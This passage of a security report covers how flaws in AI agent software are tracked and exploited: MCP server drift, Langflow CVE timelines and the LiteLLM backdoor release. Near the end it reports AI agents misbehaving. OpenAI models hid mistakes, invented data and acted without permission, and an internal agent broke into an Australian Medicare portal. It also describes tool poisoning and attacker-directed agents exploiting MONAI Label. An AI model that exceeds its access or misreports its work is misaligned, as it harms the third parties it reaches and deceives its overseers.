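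Many silent changes were harmless, since the category includes any rewritten description. A more serious group of 370 servers (4.2 per cent) moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan doesn't claim that any were malicious, and most had probably just changed hosting company. But the registry can't distinguish an ordinary move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server of the change.

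The registry also doesn't record what each server's tools do, so a maintainer could change a tool from reading files to deleting them without leaving a trace there. A CVE record wouldn't normally help, because a changed destination isn't a flaw in a particular version. Kraishan suggests that the software connecting to a server should remember the server's host and ask the user again if it changes.

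Kraishan then scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner flagged at least one serious weakness in 11.1 per cent of them. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged only 56 per cent to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 7.6 per cent of servers. For command injection, only 17 per cent of the findings checked were real. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Careless maintenance could explain both, so frequent unexplained changes are a reason to look more closely at a server but don't prove it has a flaw.

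Kraishan's scanner found no cases of tool poisoning, in which a server hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers for it, but used a broader definition that includes tools changing during a session. Neither result is good evidence of how common the attack is, because Kraishan's scanner could have missed disguised instructions and Padilla warned that such counts were only estimates.

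### The report of 253 flaws

*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 13 October 2026) reported that researchers had found flaws in 118 MCP servers, but it doesn't name them, so readers couldn't use it to check their own. The figures come from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a paper published four days earlier whose appendix lists all 273 servers tested.

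The program ToFu tests whether tools behave as described. If a tool is supposed to open files only in a project folder, for example, ToFu tries to make it open one elsewhere. A language model reads the tool's description and chooses from 74 prepared checks. ToFu then sends the tool many hostile inputs, usually for a minute, and ordinary code checks whether any broke a rule. It can therefore find flaws that don't make a program crash. Four of the servers interfered with the researchers' machine during testing, and one of them deleted files outside its folder.

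ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253. These affected 343 tools because several tools can share one flaw.

| Type | Flaws | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool repeats hostile text without making it safe |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An attacker adds false entries to the tool's log |
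| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The tool contacts an address chosen by the attacker |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | The tool runs an attacker's commands |
| Leftover file | 1 | The tool fails to remove a temporary file |

Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of the 253 flaws. Their harm depends on what later reads the tool's output or log, and some maintainers might not consider them worth a CVE ID. The mix is very different from He and colleagues' dataset, in which command injection made up 7 of 24 records. The CVE records probably overrepresent severe flaws, while ToFu counts anything that breaks a tool's stated limits.

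The 43 per cent share of affected servers doesn't apply to MCP as a whole. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 Python and JavaScript projects that had at least one tool, but only 482 would install and start. They counted only the 273 with a tool that could complete a test without being stopped by a missing password or outside service. Servers connected to company accounts, where a flaw could do the most damage, were therefore more likely to be excluded.

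The totals from other large searches also depend heavily on what researchers count as a flaw. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to examine more than 19,000 MCP server projects for the security company Trend Micro. They found that only 4.1 per cent of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Ananto and colleagues rejected only a fifth of ToFu's reports as harmless, but they required only a reproducible breach of a tool's limits, not proof that an attacker could exploit it in a real installation.

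## Langflow: from disclosure to attack

Attackers have exploited at least twelve flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents by dragging components onto a canvas and connecting them. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity list the twelve flaws for VulnCheck in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*. VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and added eleven of the twelve to it in 2026.

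Langflow is an attractive target because companies put it on the internet so that customers can use the chatbots they build with it, and it often stores keys to AI services, cloud accounts and databases. By default, it also logs in any visitor automatically. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 500 reachable copies in April 2025 (Sunkavally, 2025, *Unsafe at Any Speed*) and about 7,000 in June 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

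The table gives dates for four of the flaws. The attack dates come from VulnCheck, the security company Sysdig and the security training institute SANS.

| | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 | CVE-2026-5027 | CVE-2026-55255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Naveen Sunkavally, Horizon3.ai | Aviral Srivastava | Tenable | Four researchers, credited by username |
| First public notice | 7 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 19 June 2026 |
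| CVE record | 7 April 2025 | 20 March 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 23 June 2026 |
| Fixed version | 1.3.0 (31 March 2025) | 1.9.0 (15 April 2026) | 1.9.0 (15 April 2026) | 1.9.1 (fix merged 22 April 2026) |
| First attack seen | 10 April 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 25 June 2026 |
| KEV listing | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 | None by late October 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| From attack to KEV | 25 days | 7 days | – | 12 days |

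### Two flaws with the same cause

Langflow is meant to run its users' code, because each component on the canvas is a piece of Python. Its security therefore depends on who can supply that code. In CVE-2025-3248, a function that checked whether code was valid accepted submissions from people who hadn't logged in, and an attacker could make it run part of the code they submitted.

Sunkavally reported the flaw on GitHub on 22 February 2025, then tried a public GitHub issue, HackerOne and an email to DataStax, which backed Langflow at the time. The developers merged a fix on 5 March. Sunkavally asked MITRE for a CVE ID on 10 March, still had none on 1 April, and turned to VulnCheck, which assigned one within a day.

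Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw on 31 March, but users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes described the fix as "auth current user on code validation" and didn't mention a vulnerability, as Ullrich (2025) points out in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*. Horizon3.ai and another researcher both published working attacks on 9 April. SANS saw the first request for the vulnerable function the next day and a sharp increase in requests two days later.

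Srivastava found CVE-2026-33017 by studying that fix and looking for the same mistake elsewhere, according to an account on HackerNoon. Langflow lets users publish chatbots that strangers can use without logging in. The function that ran these public chatbots also accepted replacement designs from those strangers, including new code. Requiring a login would have broken public chatbots, so the developers had to make the function ignore replacement designs instead.

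The developers responded to Srivastava's report after about two weeks and several reminders. They merged a fix on 10 March 2026 but closed the advisory without publishing it. Srivastava explained that without a CVE ID, Dependabot wouldn't alert anyone and there would be no public record of the fix. The developers, who said the process was new to them, reopened and published the advisory.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 March at 20:05 UTC, a day later than Srivastava does. It puts the first attempted attack at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, just under 20 hours later. OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) shows that the CVE record was published on 20 March at 04:52 UTC. Someone watching only CVE records would have learned of the flaw almost 37 hours after the attacks began.

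### An exploited flaw with no fixed release

CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to KEV on 25 March, when the fix existed only in development versions. The NVD and GitHub's central advisory database both listed 1.8.2, the newest stable release, as fixed, and its release notes also implied that it contained the fix. The maintainers' advisory listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but it wasn't out yet.

In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) tested Langflow 1.8.2 for JFrog by running a published attack against the Python package and the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program. The attack worked on both. After they alerted the maintainers, GitHub's database was updated with the correct range of affected versions. Version 1.9.0 came out three weeks after the KEV listing. Until then, users could take Langflow offline, restrict access to the vulnerable function or install a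 nightly build, an automatic snapshot of unfinished work.

A user who had promptly updated to 1.8.2 could have run a scanner and found no problem while still being open to attack. The record for CVE-2026-55255 had a similar but less dangerous error. According to NVD, it first named 1.9.2 as the fixed version and later changed this to 1.9.1, so the error would only have caused false alarms for users on 1.9.1.

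Tenable had more trouble reaching the maintainers about CVE-2026-5027, which let an attacker write files anywhere on the server. It tried three times in January and February 2026, then disclosed the flaw on 27 March, before a fix was available. As a CNA, it published the CVE record the same day. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw, but the CVE record still doesn't give a fixed version, although the NVD's product list does. The Hacker News added the fix to its June report eight weeks after the release, when Tenable passed on the maintainers' confirmation.

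Tenable scored the flaw 8.8, assuming an attacker needs a login. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that Langflow's automatic login removes that requirement. Changing only that assumption would raise the score to 9.8, the same as for CVE-2025-3248.

### The claim that July 2026 was a first

CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw, to KEV on 5 May 2025 (GCVE, 2025). Sunkavally had described Langflow that April as a tool for building agentic workflows. CISA added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, in July 2026, which was Langflow's fourth listing according to VulnCheck's table. *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) wrongly describes the July listing as the first for an AI agent platform.

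Searching KEV for "Langflow" would have caught the mistake. Callahan also quotes Sysdig's report that another Langflow flaw used in the same attack had been in KEV since March. The error matters because it makes the danger look new, when organisations running Langflow had already received three official warnings.

CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with CVE-2025-3248 but only three days for CVE-2026-55255. The shorter deadline came under a June 2026 directive that sets priorities by risk. The attack had come to light twelve days before CISA added CVE-2026-55255 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, so an agency that waited for the listing and then used the full three days would have been exposed for at least fifteen days.

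### How researchers notice attacks

Sysdig's report on CVE-2026-33017 relied on honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers put online for attackers to find. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers in different regions. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so an attack is easier to recognise there than among a company's normal traffic. Because these copies were working software, Sysdig could also see what intruders did after breaking in.

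Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four of them sent the same test within about 35 minutes, apparently using a common scanning tool. Attackers using the other addresses looked through the server's files, tried to install more software and copied passwords and keys. There may have been fewer than six attackers, since Sysdig thinks the first four addresses may have belonged to one operator, and the other two both sent stolen data to the same server.

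Sysdig presents the 20-hour gap as part of a general collapse in the time from disclosure to attack, though Lbath and colleagues found that median times have been steady since 2022. Sysdig also sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. The timestamps are still good evidence that attackers moved quickly in this case.

The table's dates show when someone first saw an attack, and attacks may have begun earlier. On 12 May, 46 days after Tenable's announcement, VulnCheck set up the decoy that caught the first known attack on CVE-2026-5027. An intruder got in eight days later, but the decoy could not have recorded any attack before it was set up. Decoys also tend to attract people who scan the whole internet, and may never record an attacker who targets a particular company.

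Sensor networks watch many more addresses, usually in less detail. SANS runs decoys that record which function a visitor asked for, but only some record the contents of the request. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that GreyNoise, another sensor operator, had seen more than 370 addresses try to exploit CVE-2025-3248 in about a month. The Shadowserver Foundation's decoys were still receiving such attempts on 28 October 2026, nearly nineteen months after the fix. GCVE labels these as attempts and CISA's evidence as successful exploitation. Sensors can show that attackers are trying to exploit a flaw, but usually can't show whether anyone has been harmed.

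Incident response can show that. After a break-in, investigators use the computer's logs and leftover files to work out how the intruder got in and what they took. Victims often keep the results private, and the intruder may have damaged the evidence. On another VulnCheck decoy, an intruder mining cryptocurrency turned off the audit log on 10 June and was still active on 25 June. The intruder who exploited CVE-2026-5027 had been inside for 19 days before VulnCheck's staff investigated, even though the company had set up the computer to be attacked. An ordinary business not expecting an intruder might take much longer to start investigating.

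### The most severe flaw drew the least effort

*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes one operator who used two flaws against one copy of Langflow. Sysdig had seen this operator try CVE-2026-33017 on 22 June. On 25 June, the operator got a list of the users' agents from Langflow, then used CVE-2026-55255 to send requests to agents that belonged to other people, asking for their secret keys. This took two requests. The operator then returned to CVE-2026-33017 and made about four rounds of attempts to install software on the server.

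Clark gives CVE-2026-55255 a score of 9.9 and CVE-2026-33017 a score of 9.3. Exploiting CVE-2026-55255 requires a login and an agent's identifier, which is too long to guess. The flaw is mainly useful on a service with many customers, where it lets one customer use another's agents and their stored keys. On a server with a single owner, it adds nothing for an attacker who can already run any code through CVE-2026-33017. CVSS scores are higher for flaws that cross a boundary between customers, so a team that patched in order of score would have fixed CVE-2026-55255 first, even though most attackers had little use for it.

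This is a single case, and Clark's explanation of the operator's choices is an inference, but it fits the behaviour well. The operator repeated the same steps in the same order and tried a failing download about five times, which suggests a script rather than careful selection of targets. Clark found no sign that an AI system was running the attack.

### What a missing KEV entry means

A KEV listing is strong evidence that someone has attacked a flaw, because CISA requires reliable evidence of exploitation. It doesn't show how widespread the attacks are. CISA listed CVE-2026-55255 after Clark reported one operator making two requests, and Clark's report is the only one it added to the flaw's CVE record.

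CVE-2026-5027 has much more evidence of exploitation but is not listed in KEV. VulnCheck saw an intruder use it to take over a decoy, install remote-control software and collect passwords. Shadowserver also recorded an attempt in July (GCVE, 2026). VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoys using CVE-2026-5027, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2025-3248, and only CVE-2025-3248 is in KEV. The Stack noted that CVE-2026-5027 was missing a week after the first reports, and it was still missing in late October.

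The CVE record could also mislead a reader checking it for signs of attack. Its CISA assessment lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made that assessment on 27 March, 17 minutes after Tenable published the record, and hadn't revised it by October. EPSS put the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 5 per cent on 21 October, five months after VulnCheck's decoy was attacked.

Of the twelve Langflow flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue, six are also in CISA's KEV catalogue. CISA listed one of them on the same day as VulnCheck and another 157 days later; the median delay for the six was 17 days. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it gains from showing that the free government list is incomplete, and it may accept weaker evidence than CISA does. Even so, an organisation that treated the other six flaws as unexploited would have taken a considerable risk.

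CVE-2024-37014, one of those six, also shows that it can be hard to dismiss a flaw in advance. In 2025 Sunkavally called it and several similar records questionable because they seemed to assume that Langflow had no login or that the attacker could already log in. VulnCheck added it to its catalogue in August 2026. If many owners leave automatic login on, an attack that depends on it will work in many places.

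### A slow attack and one without a record

Attacks can also begin long after a patch is released. Attackers reportedly started exploiting CVE-2025-59528, which lets them run code on servers that host the agent framework Flowise, about seven months after its patch. A team that had put off the update might have concluded from months without reported attacks that the danger was over. Earlier attacks could also have gone unnoticed.

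The attack on MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, came before any public record of the flaw. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that an attacker told a group of AI agents to take control of servers at several East Asian universities. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The agents found that MONAI Label's upload feature let them write files where they shouldn't have been able to, and were doing so about 11 minutes after they began mapping the program.

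The agents failed to get into two other targets, despite spending some 16 hours on one university's database and trying more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. The 11-minute result therefore shows how fast agents can find an easy flaw, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against well-defended software.

Amazon learned all this because the attacker had left the agents' server open to the internet, with a full history of their instructions and output. Few investigators get such detailed evidence, and a more careful attacker would not have exposed it. Amazon found the server on 10 September and published its report on 20 November. CISA added the flaw to KEV three days later, 76 days after the campaign began. During that time, a hospital that used MONAI Label could not have learned of the danger from CVE records or KEV, but keeping the tool off the open internet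 would have protected it.

### Expel's figure of 4.2 per cent

Expel, a security monitoring company, tried to estimate what share of AI-related flaws attackers use. It tracked more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 vendors and found "exploitation evidence" for 4.2 per cent, or about 53.

Expel's definition of evidence covers reports of real attacks and KEV listings, as well as published demonstrations, vendors' advisories and changes in EPSS scores. A flaw can therefore count even if no one has attacked it. For CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code, the only sign of likely exploitation that Expel gives is a demonstration on GitHub.

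In other respects the count is probably too low. Expel profiles ten products and gives a "top three" list of flaws for each. For nine of them, it counts exactly three flaws with evidence of exploitation, which seems to reflect the length of the list rather than the number Expel found. For Langflow it counts six, the same six that are in KEV. Using VulnCheck's count of twelve would raise the exploited share of the 121 Langflow flaws that Expel tracks from 5 to 10 per cent. Some of Expel's totals also disagree. For example, LangChain has 82 CVEs in the summary table but 55 in the text below it.

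Expel benefits from a low figure because it offers to narrow many CVEs down to the few worth fixing. Sysdig and VulnCheck sell tools for detecting or tracking attacks, so they benefit when attacks seem common. It is still plausible that attackers use only a small share of published flaws, since about nine in ten of Langflow's flaws have no reported attack even on VulnCheck's longer list. But the 4.2 per cent figure doesn't give the chance that a particular flaw is dangerous, because it averages over products as different as a code library on a laptop and a Langflow server on the open internet.

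Expel also examined whether three large scanner makers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had published checks for the flaws it ranked highest. All three covered the six Langflow flaws among them, but coverage for Flowise was only 33 per cent. Those figures may be too low, because Qualys rarely publishes its check numbers and Expel looked at only one group of Tenable's checks.

### Do advisories and public fixes help attackers?

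An advisory can inform attackers as well as users. When attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began, Sysdig found no public repository with a ready-made exploit. But the advisory named the vulnerable function and explained how code could reach it, and Sysdig believes this was enough for attackers to build their own.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working attacks, which makes embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy in coordinated disclosure, less effective. In an open-source project, the fix is often such a clue, because developers merge it in public before they release it. Madhavapeddy recommends patching and releasing faster.

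Srivastava gave Langflow's developers the strongest argument against publishing less, which is that attackers can study the code whether or not there is an advisory, but most users won't, and their tools won't alert them without one. Srivastava had found the flaw by reading the previous fix, and an attacker could have done the same. The attackers who targeted MONAI Label didn't need a fix or an advisory.

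Langflow's history gives some support to both positions. Miggo records that the fix for CVE-2026-55255 was public from 22 April. The first known attack came 64 days later, six days after the advisory. For CVE-2025-3248, the first known attack came 36 days after the fix and one day after researchers published working attacks. In both cases, attackers seem to have waited for somebody to explain the flaw. The evidence for this is weaker for CVE-2026-55255, because attacks on it look like ordinary requests, so earlier ones could have gone unnoticed. Attackers with better AI tools may not wait as long.

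The timing of Langflow's advisory for CVE-2026-33017 did more harm than the decision to disclose the flaw. The developers published the advisory 29 days before they released a stable version with the fix, so attackers had the explanation while most users had no update to install. Releasing the two together would have avoided this, and merging the fix shortly before the release would have left less time for anyone to study it. By contrast, Tenable published details of CVE-2026-5027 only after trying three times to reach the developers to arrange a fix.

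Leaving the technical details out of the advisory might have slowed the attackers, but it would also have made it harder for users to protect themselves. While there was no fixed version, Sysdig advised users to restrict access to the vulnerable function, which required knowing which function it was.

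## Incidents that are not vulnerabilities: the LiteLLM backdoor and OpenAI's agent reports

On 21 October 2026, an attacker reached the users of LiteLLM by taking over the process that publishes it. The attack needed no flaw in LiteLLM's code, unlike the attacks on Langflow, which used flaws that its maintainers could number and repair. LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program call more than 100 language models in one format. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean developers' summary of the attack, points out that the server version keeps the keys to those models in one database, so a thief who breaks into one server gets the keys to every account it uses.

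### How the malicious release came out

The attack began in May, when LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company quickly noticed, replaced the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the key to enter the platform.

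The platform held a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. The attacker used it to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers. A release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

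LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0, so a user who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, and gave the attacker a way to run more code later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
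| 21 October, 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff notice |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering the release |
| 13:41 | Socket, a security company, publishes a warning |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the last Docker images |
| About 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen cloud credentials |
| 23 October, 21:00 | LiteLLM publishes its analysis of the cause |

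The release was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images stayed up 50 minutes longer, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

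People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during that time without specifying a version were exposed. Those who had pinned an earlier version were safe, unlike those who had pinned a vulnerable version of Anthropic's review tool.

### What the maintainers published

LiteLLM posted its first notice on 21 October and kept adding to it until 15 November. It initially said that the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server. The analysis of 23 October instead attributed the attack to the uncancelled key, but the advice to users didn't depend on the cause. LiteLLM left the original text in place with a note that parts of it were wrong, which preserves the history but could mislead anyone who reads an old copy.

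The notice also said that "all previous versions are safe", which was true only with respect to this malware. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 have a different serious flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which Dholakia and Jaffer had already announced in *Security Update*. A user who switched to one of those versions to avoid the malware would have been exposed to that flaw.

LiteLLM's website has 17 posts tagged as incident reports. Many describe outages or unexpected bills, but one from March describes something closer to a vulnerability, which readers who expect only outages could miss. In some set-ups, LiteLLM copied users' secret keys into logs that administrators and others could read. The post rates the problem as high severity and lists its duration as unknown.

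### Why a CVE record fits poorly

In a 2018 message to the CVE Program's Board, a member noted that more malicious packages were receiving CVE IDs and suggested that two kinds might need different treatment (CVE Program, 2018). The example was CVE-2018-3779, for a Ruby package that contained a backdoor. The program's current rules let the CNA decide whether to assign a CVE ID to a tampered product such as LiteLLM 1.107.0.

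CVE-2026-42208, an ordinary LiteLLM flaw, is the kind of problem the format is meant to record. The server checked keys in a way that let an attacker interfere with its database queries. An outsider reported the flaw through the company's bounty programme, LiteLLM fixed it and published a GHSA, and users could remove it by installing version 1.83.7 or later.

The malicious release had no faulty code to correct. The malware wasn't in the source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub, so reviewing that code would not have revealed it. Users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2, then replace every password and key accessible from the computer. A scanner run a week later would detect a clean version of LiteLLM and raise no alert, although the attacker might still have the owner's passwords.

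Version numbers also fail to identify some of the people affected. Docker users often request the image labelled "latest", which for about two and a half hours was the malicious one. These users need dates to find out whether they were exposed, as customers did with EchoLeak.

A CVE ID could still be useful. In the dispute over OpenClaw, Bressers worried about companies that ignore anything without one, and an ID would give them at least some warning. But the warning would probably come after this release was gone, because it was available for less than three hours.

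### Malicious-package identifiers

OSV gives malicious packages their own identifiers, which begin with "MAL". The records come from a public collection run by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. LiteLLM's record has a list of malicious versions, a description of what the malware does, and digital fingerprints of its files, but no severity score or fixed version. An investigator can use the fingerprints to look for traces on a computer even after someone has removed the package.

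LiteLLM already had one of these records, because attackers had published two malicious versions in March. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, put the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and say PyPI isolated the packages after about 40 minutes. Three databases then gave the attack three identifiers:

| Identifier | Publication date in the record (UTC) |
|---|---|
| OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) | 24 March, 11:15 |
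| OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) | 24 March, 16:15 |
| OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) | 25 March, 14:25 |

The first date seems to be when an automated analysis flagged the package, not when the public could read about it. According to its history, the record was first imported into the collection at 22:11 that evening. If the first date is not the publication date, the Python advisory came out first.

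The collection's maintainers added the October release, version 1.107.0, to the March record rather than giving it a new MAL identifier. A scanner that looks up an installed version will find the match, but a person searching for records published in the past week would miss it, because the publication date is still 24 March. The record was last changed on 29 October but doesn't show when version 1.107.0 was added, so the delay between the release and its listing can't be measured.

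The combined record also contradicts itself. Its main description explains how version 1.107.0 steals credentials, but in an automated entry further down, Amazon Inspector, Amazon's security scanning service, reports nothing harmful in the same version. Someone who read only that entry could decide to keep the package. The record's list of hostile domains includes the March attackers' domain but omits the address used in October, which appears only in the description. A firewall that took its blocklist from that field would therefore miss the October address.

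GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) has a copy of the record. It links the MAL identifier to the Python advisory but gives no CVE ID for either attack, so someone watching only CVE records would have had no reason to look at this entry.

Security companies gave the earliest warnings. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came out 18 minutes after PyPI stopped offering the release, while the Docker images were still available. Socket sells protection against such packages, so it has a commercial reason to publish quickly, which benefited its readers in this case. No public notice came early enough to prevent the PyPI downloads, so people who had downloaded the release could only clean up afterward. The attacker was trying out stolen credentials less than three hours after Socket's notice appeared.

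### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

In the second case, the harmful software was working as built and nobody had tampered with it. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of its models behaving in unexpected or unauthorised ways, and promised to publish such reports regularly. All six cases happened during training or evaluation, and they included hiding mistakes, inventing data and acting without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI's rules for what to report also cover attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing an internal process for raising such problems.

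By 16 October the series had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the last four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new cases critical, although it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

None of this fits a CVE record. A model inventing data during a test isn't a flaw in a version that a customer has installed, and OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs excludes model behaviour. Some of the models were internal and unavailable to customers. The reports help people decide how much access to give an agent, because they describe what agents do with it.

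The series is weakened by OpenAI's control over what to look for and what to publish. A rise in reported cases could mean that its agents are getting worse or that it is searching more thoroughly, and a competitor that never searched would have no cases to report.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June, one OpenAI agent broke into a website outside the company, an Australian government site with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. It was an internal agent and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the break-in, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

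| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
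| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives the date the agency contacted OpenAI. It dates the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference. It also reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach.

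The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had not recorded it for the first 54 days, and found it only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which the company began after an incident in July involving Hugging Face. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the government told the public 14 days after that.

The first delay is a failure of monitoring. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew whose system its agent had entered. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and for how the company responded. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner.

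The way OpenAI reported the breach probably added to the third delay. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for public tips about weaknesses in the agency's systems, which staff checked once a day. They treated the email much like a researcher's report, testing whether the weakness was real and telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". But the email also disclosed that OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness to read internal files and write a small test file to the server. That made it an incident, which would normally require the agency to preserve evidence and warn senior officials immediately. A phone call to the agency's security chief might have saved several days.

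OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. This finding comes from the company responsible for the breach, though OpenAI offered Services Australia evidence to support it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government's announcement confirmed the agent had reached non-public files.

OpenAI published its first six public reports six days after its email and eight days before the announcement. The reports described misbehaviour in training but did not mention that an agent had broken into a government website. The documents show that government staff were worried the company would reveal the breach before they were ready. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*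 (Stanciuc, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had handled the matter badly.

The portal's weakness was separate from the agent's behaviour. Services Australia could fix the portal, but that wouldn't stop the agent from trying other websites. If the weakness was in software that other organisations also run, they would need a CVE record for it.

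### Where such events are recorded

Several public trackers collect incidents involving AI. Their inclusion criteria differ, so the two cases fit some trackers much better than others.

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a published account, usually a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Its numbering passed 1,000 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles for AI incidents and for "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. It groups articles about the same event. Its totals are therefore larger, but they rise and fall with press coverage as well as with the number of incidents.

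MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies from real attacks and from tests by researchers. MITRE also runs a scheme in which organisations submit incidents confidentially and members receive anonymised versions. OWASP has a volunteer-run list of exploits and incidents involving agents, each linked to a type of threat in OWASP's guidance.

| Tracker | Main source | LiteLLM release | Medicare breach |
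|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted press reports | Doubtful: the target was AI software, but no AI system caused the harm | Clear fit |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Doubtful, for the same reason | Clear fit |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case studies of attacks on AI systems | Good fit, as an attack through the supply chain | Poor fit: the AI system was the attacker |
| OWASP's agent list | Public reports, chosen by volunteers | Good fit | Good fit |
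| Malicious-package records | Automated scanners and researchers | Recorded under the March identifier | Outside their scope |
| Security companies' blogs | Their own research | Covered within hours | Mostly commentary on other people's reports |

The table compares the cases with each tracker's purpose, and an editor could reasonably decide a doubtful case either way. People disagree about whether the term "AI incident" covers a supply-chain attack on AI software. A researcher studying how AI systems cause harm would leave out the LiteLLM backdoor, while a company that runs agents would want to know about it more than about most other entries.

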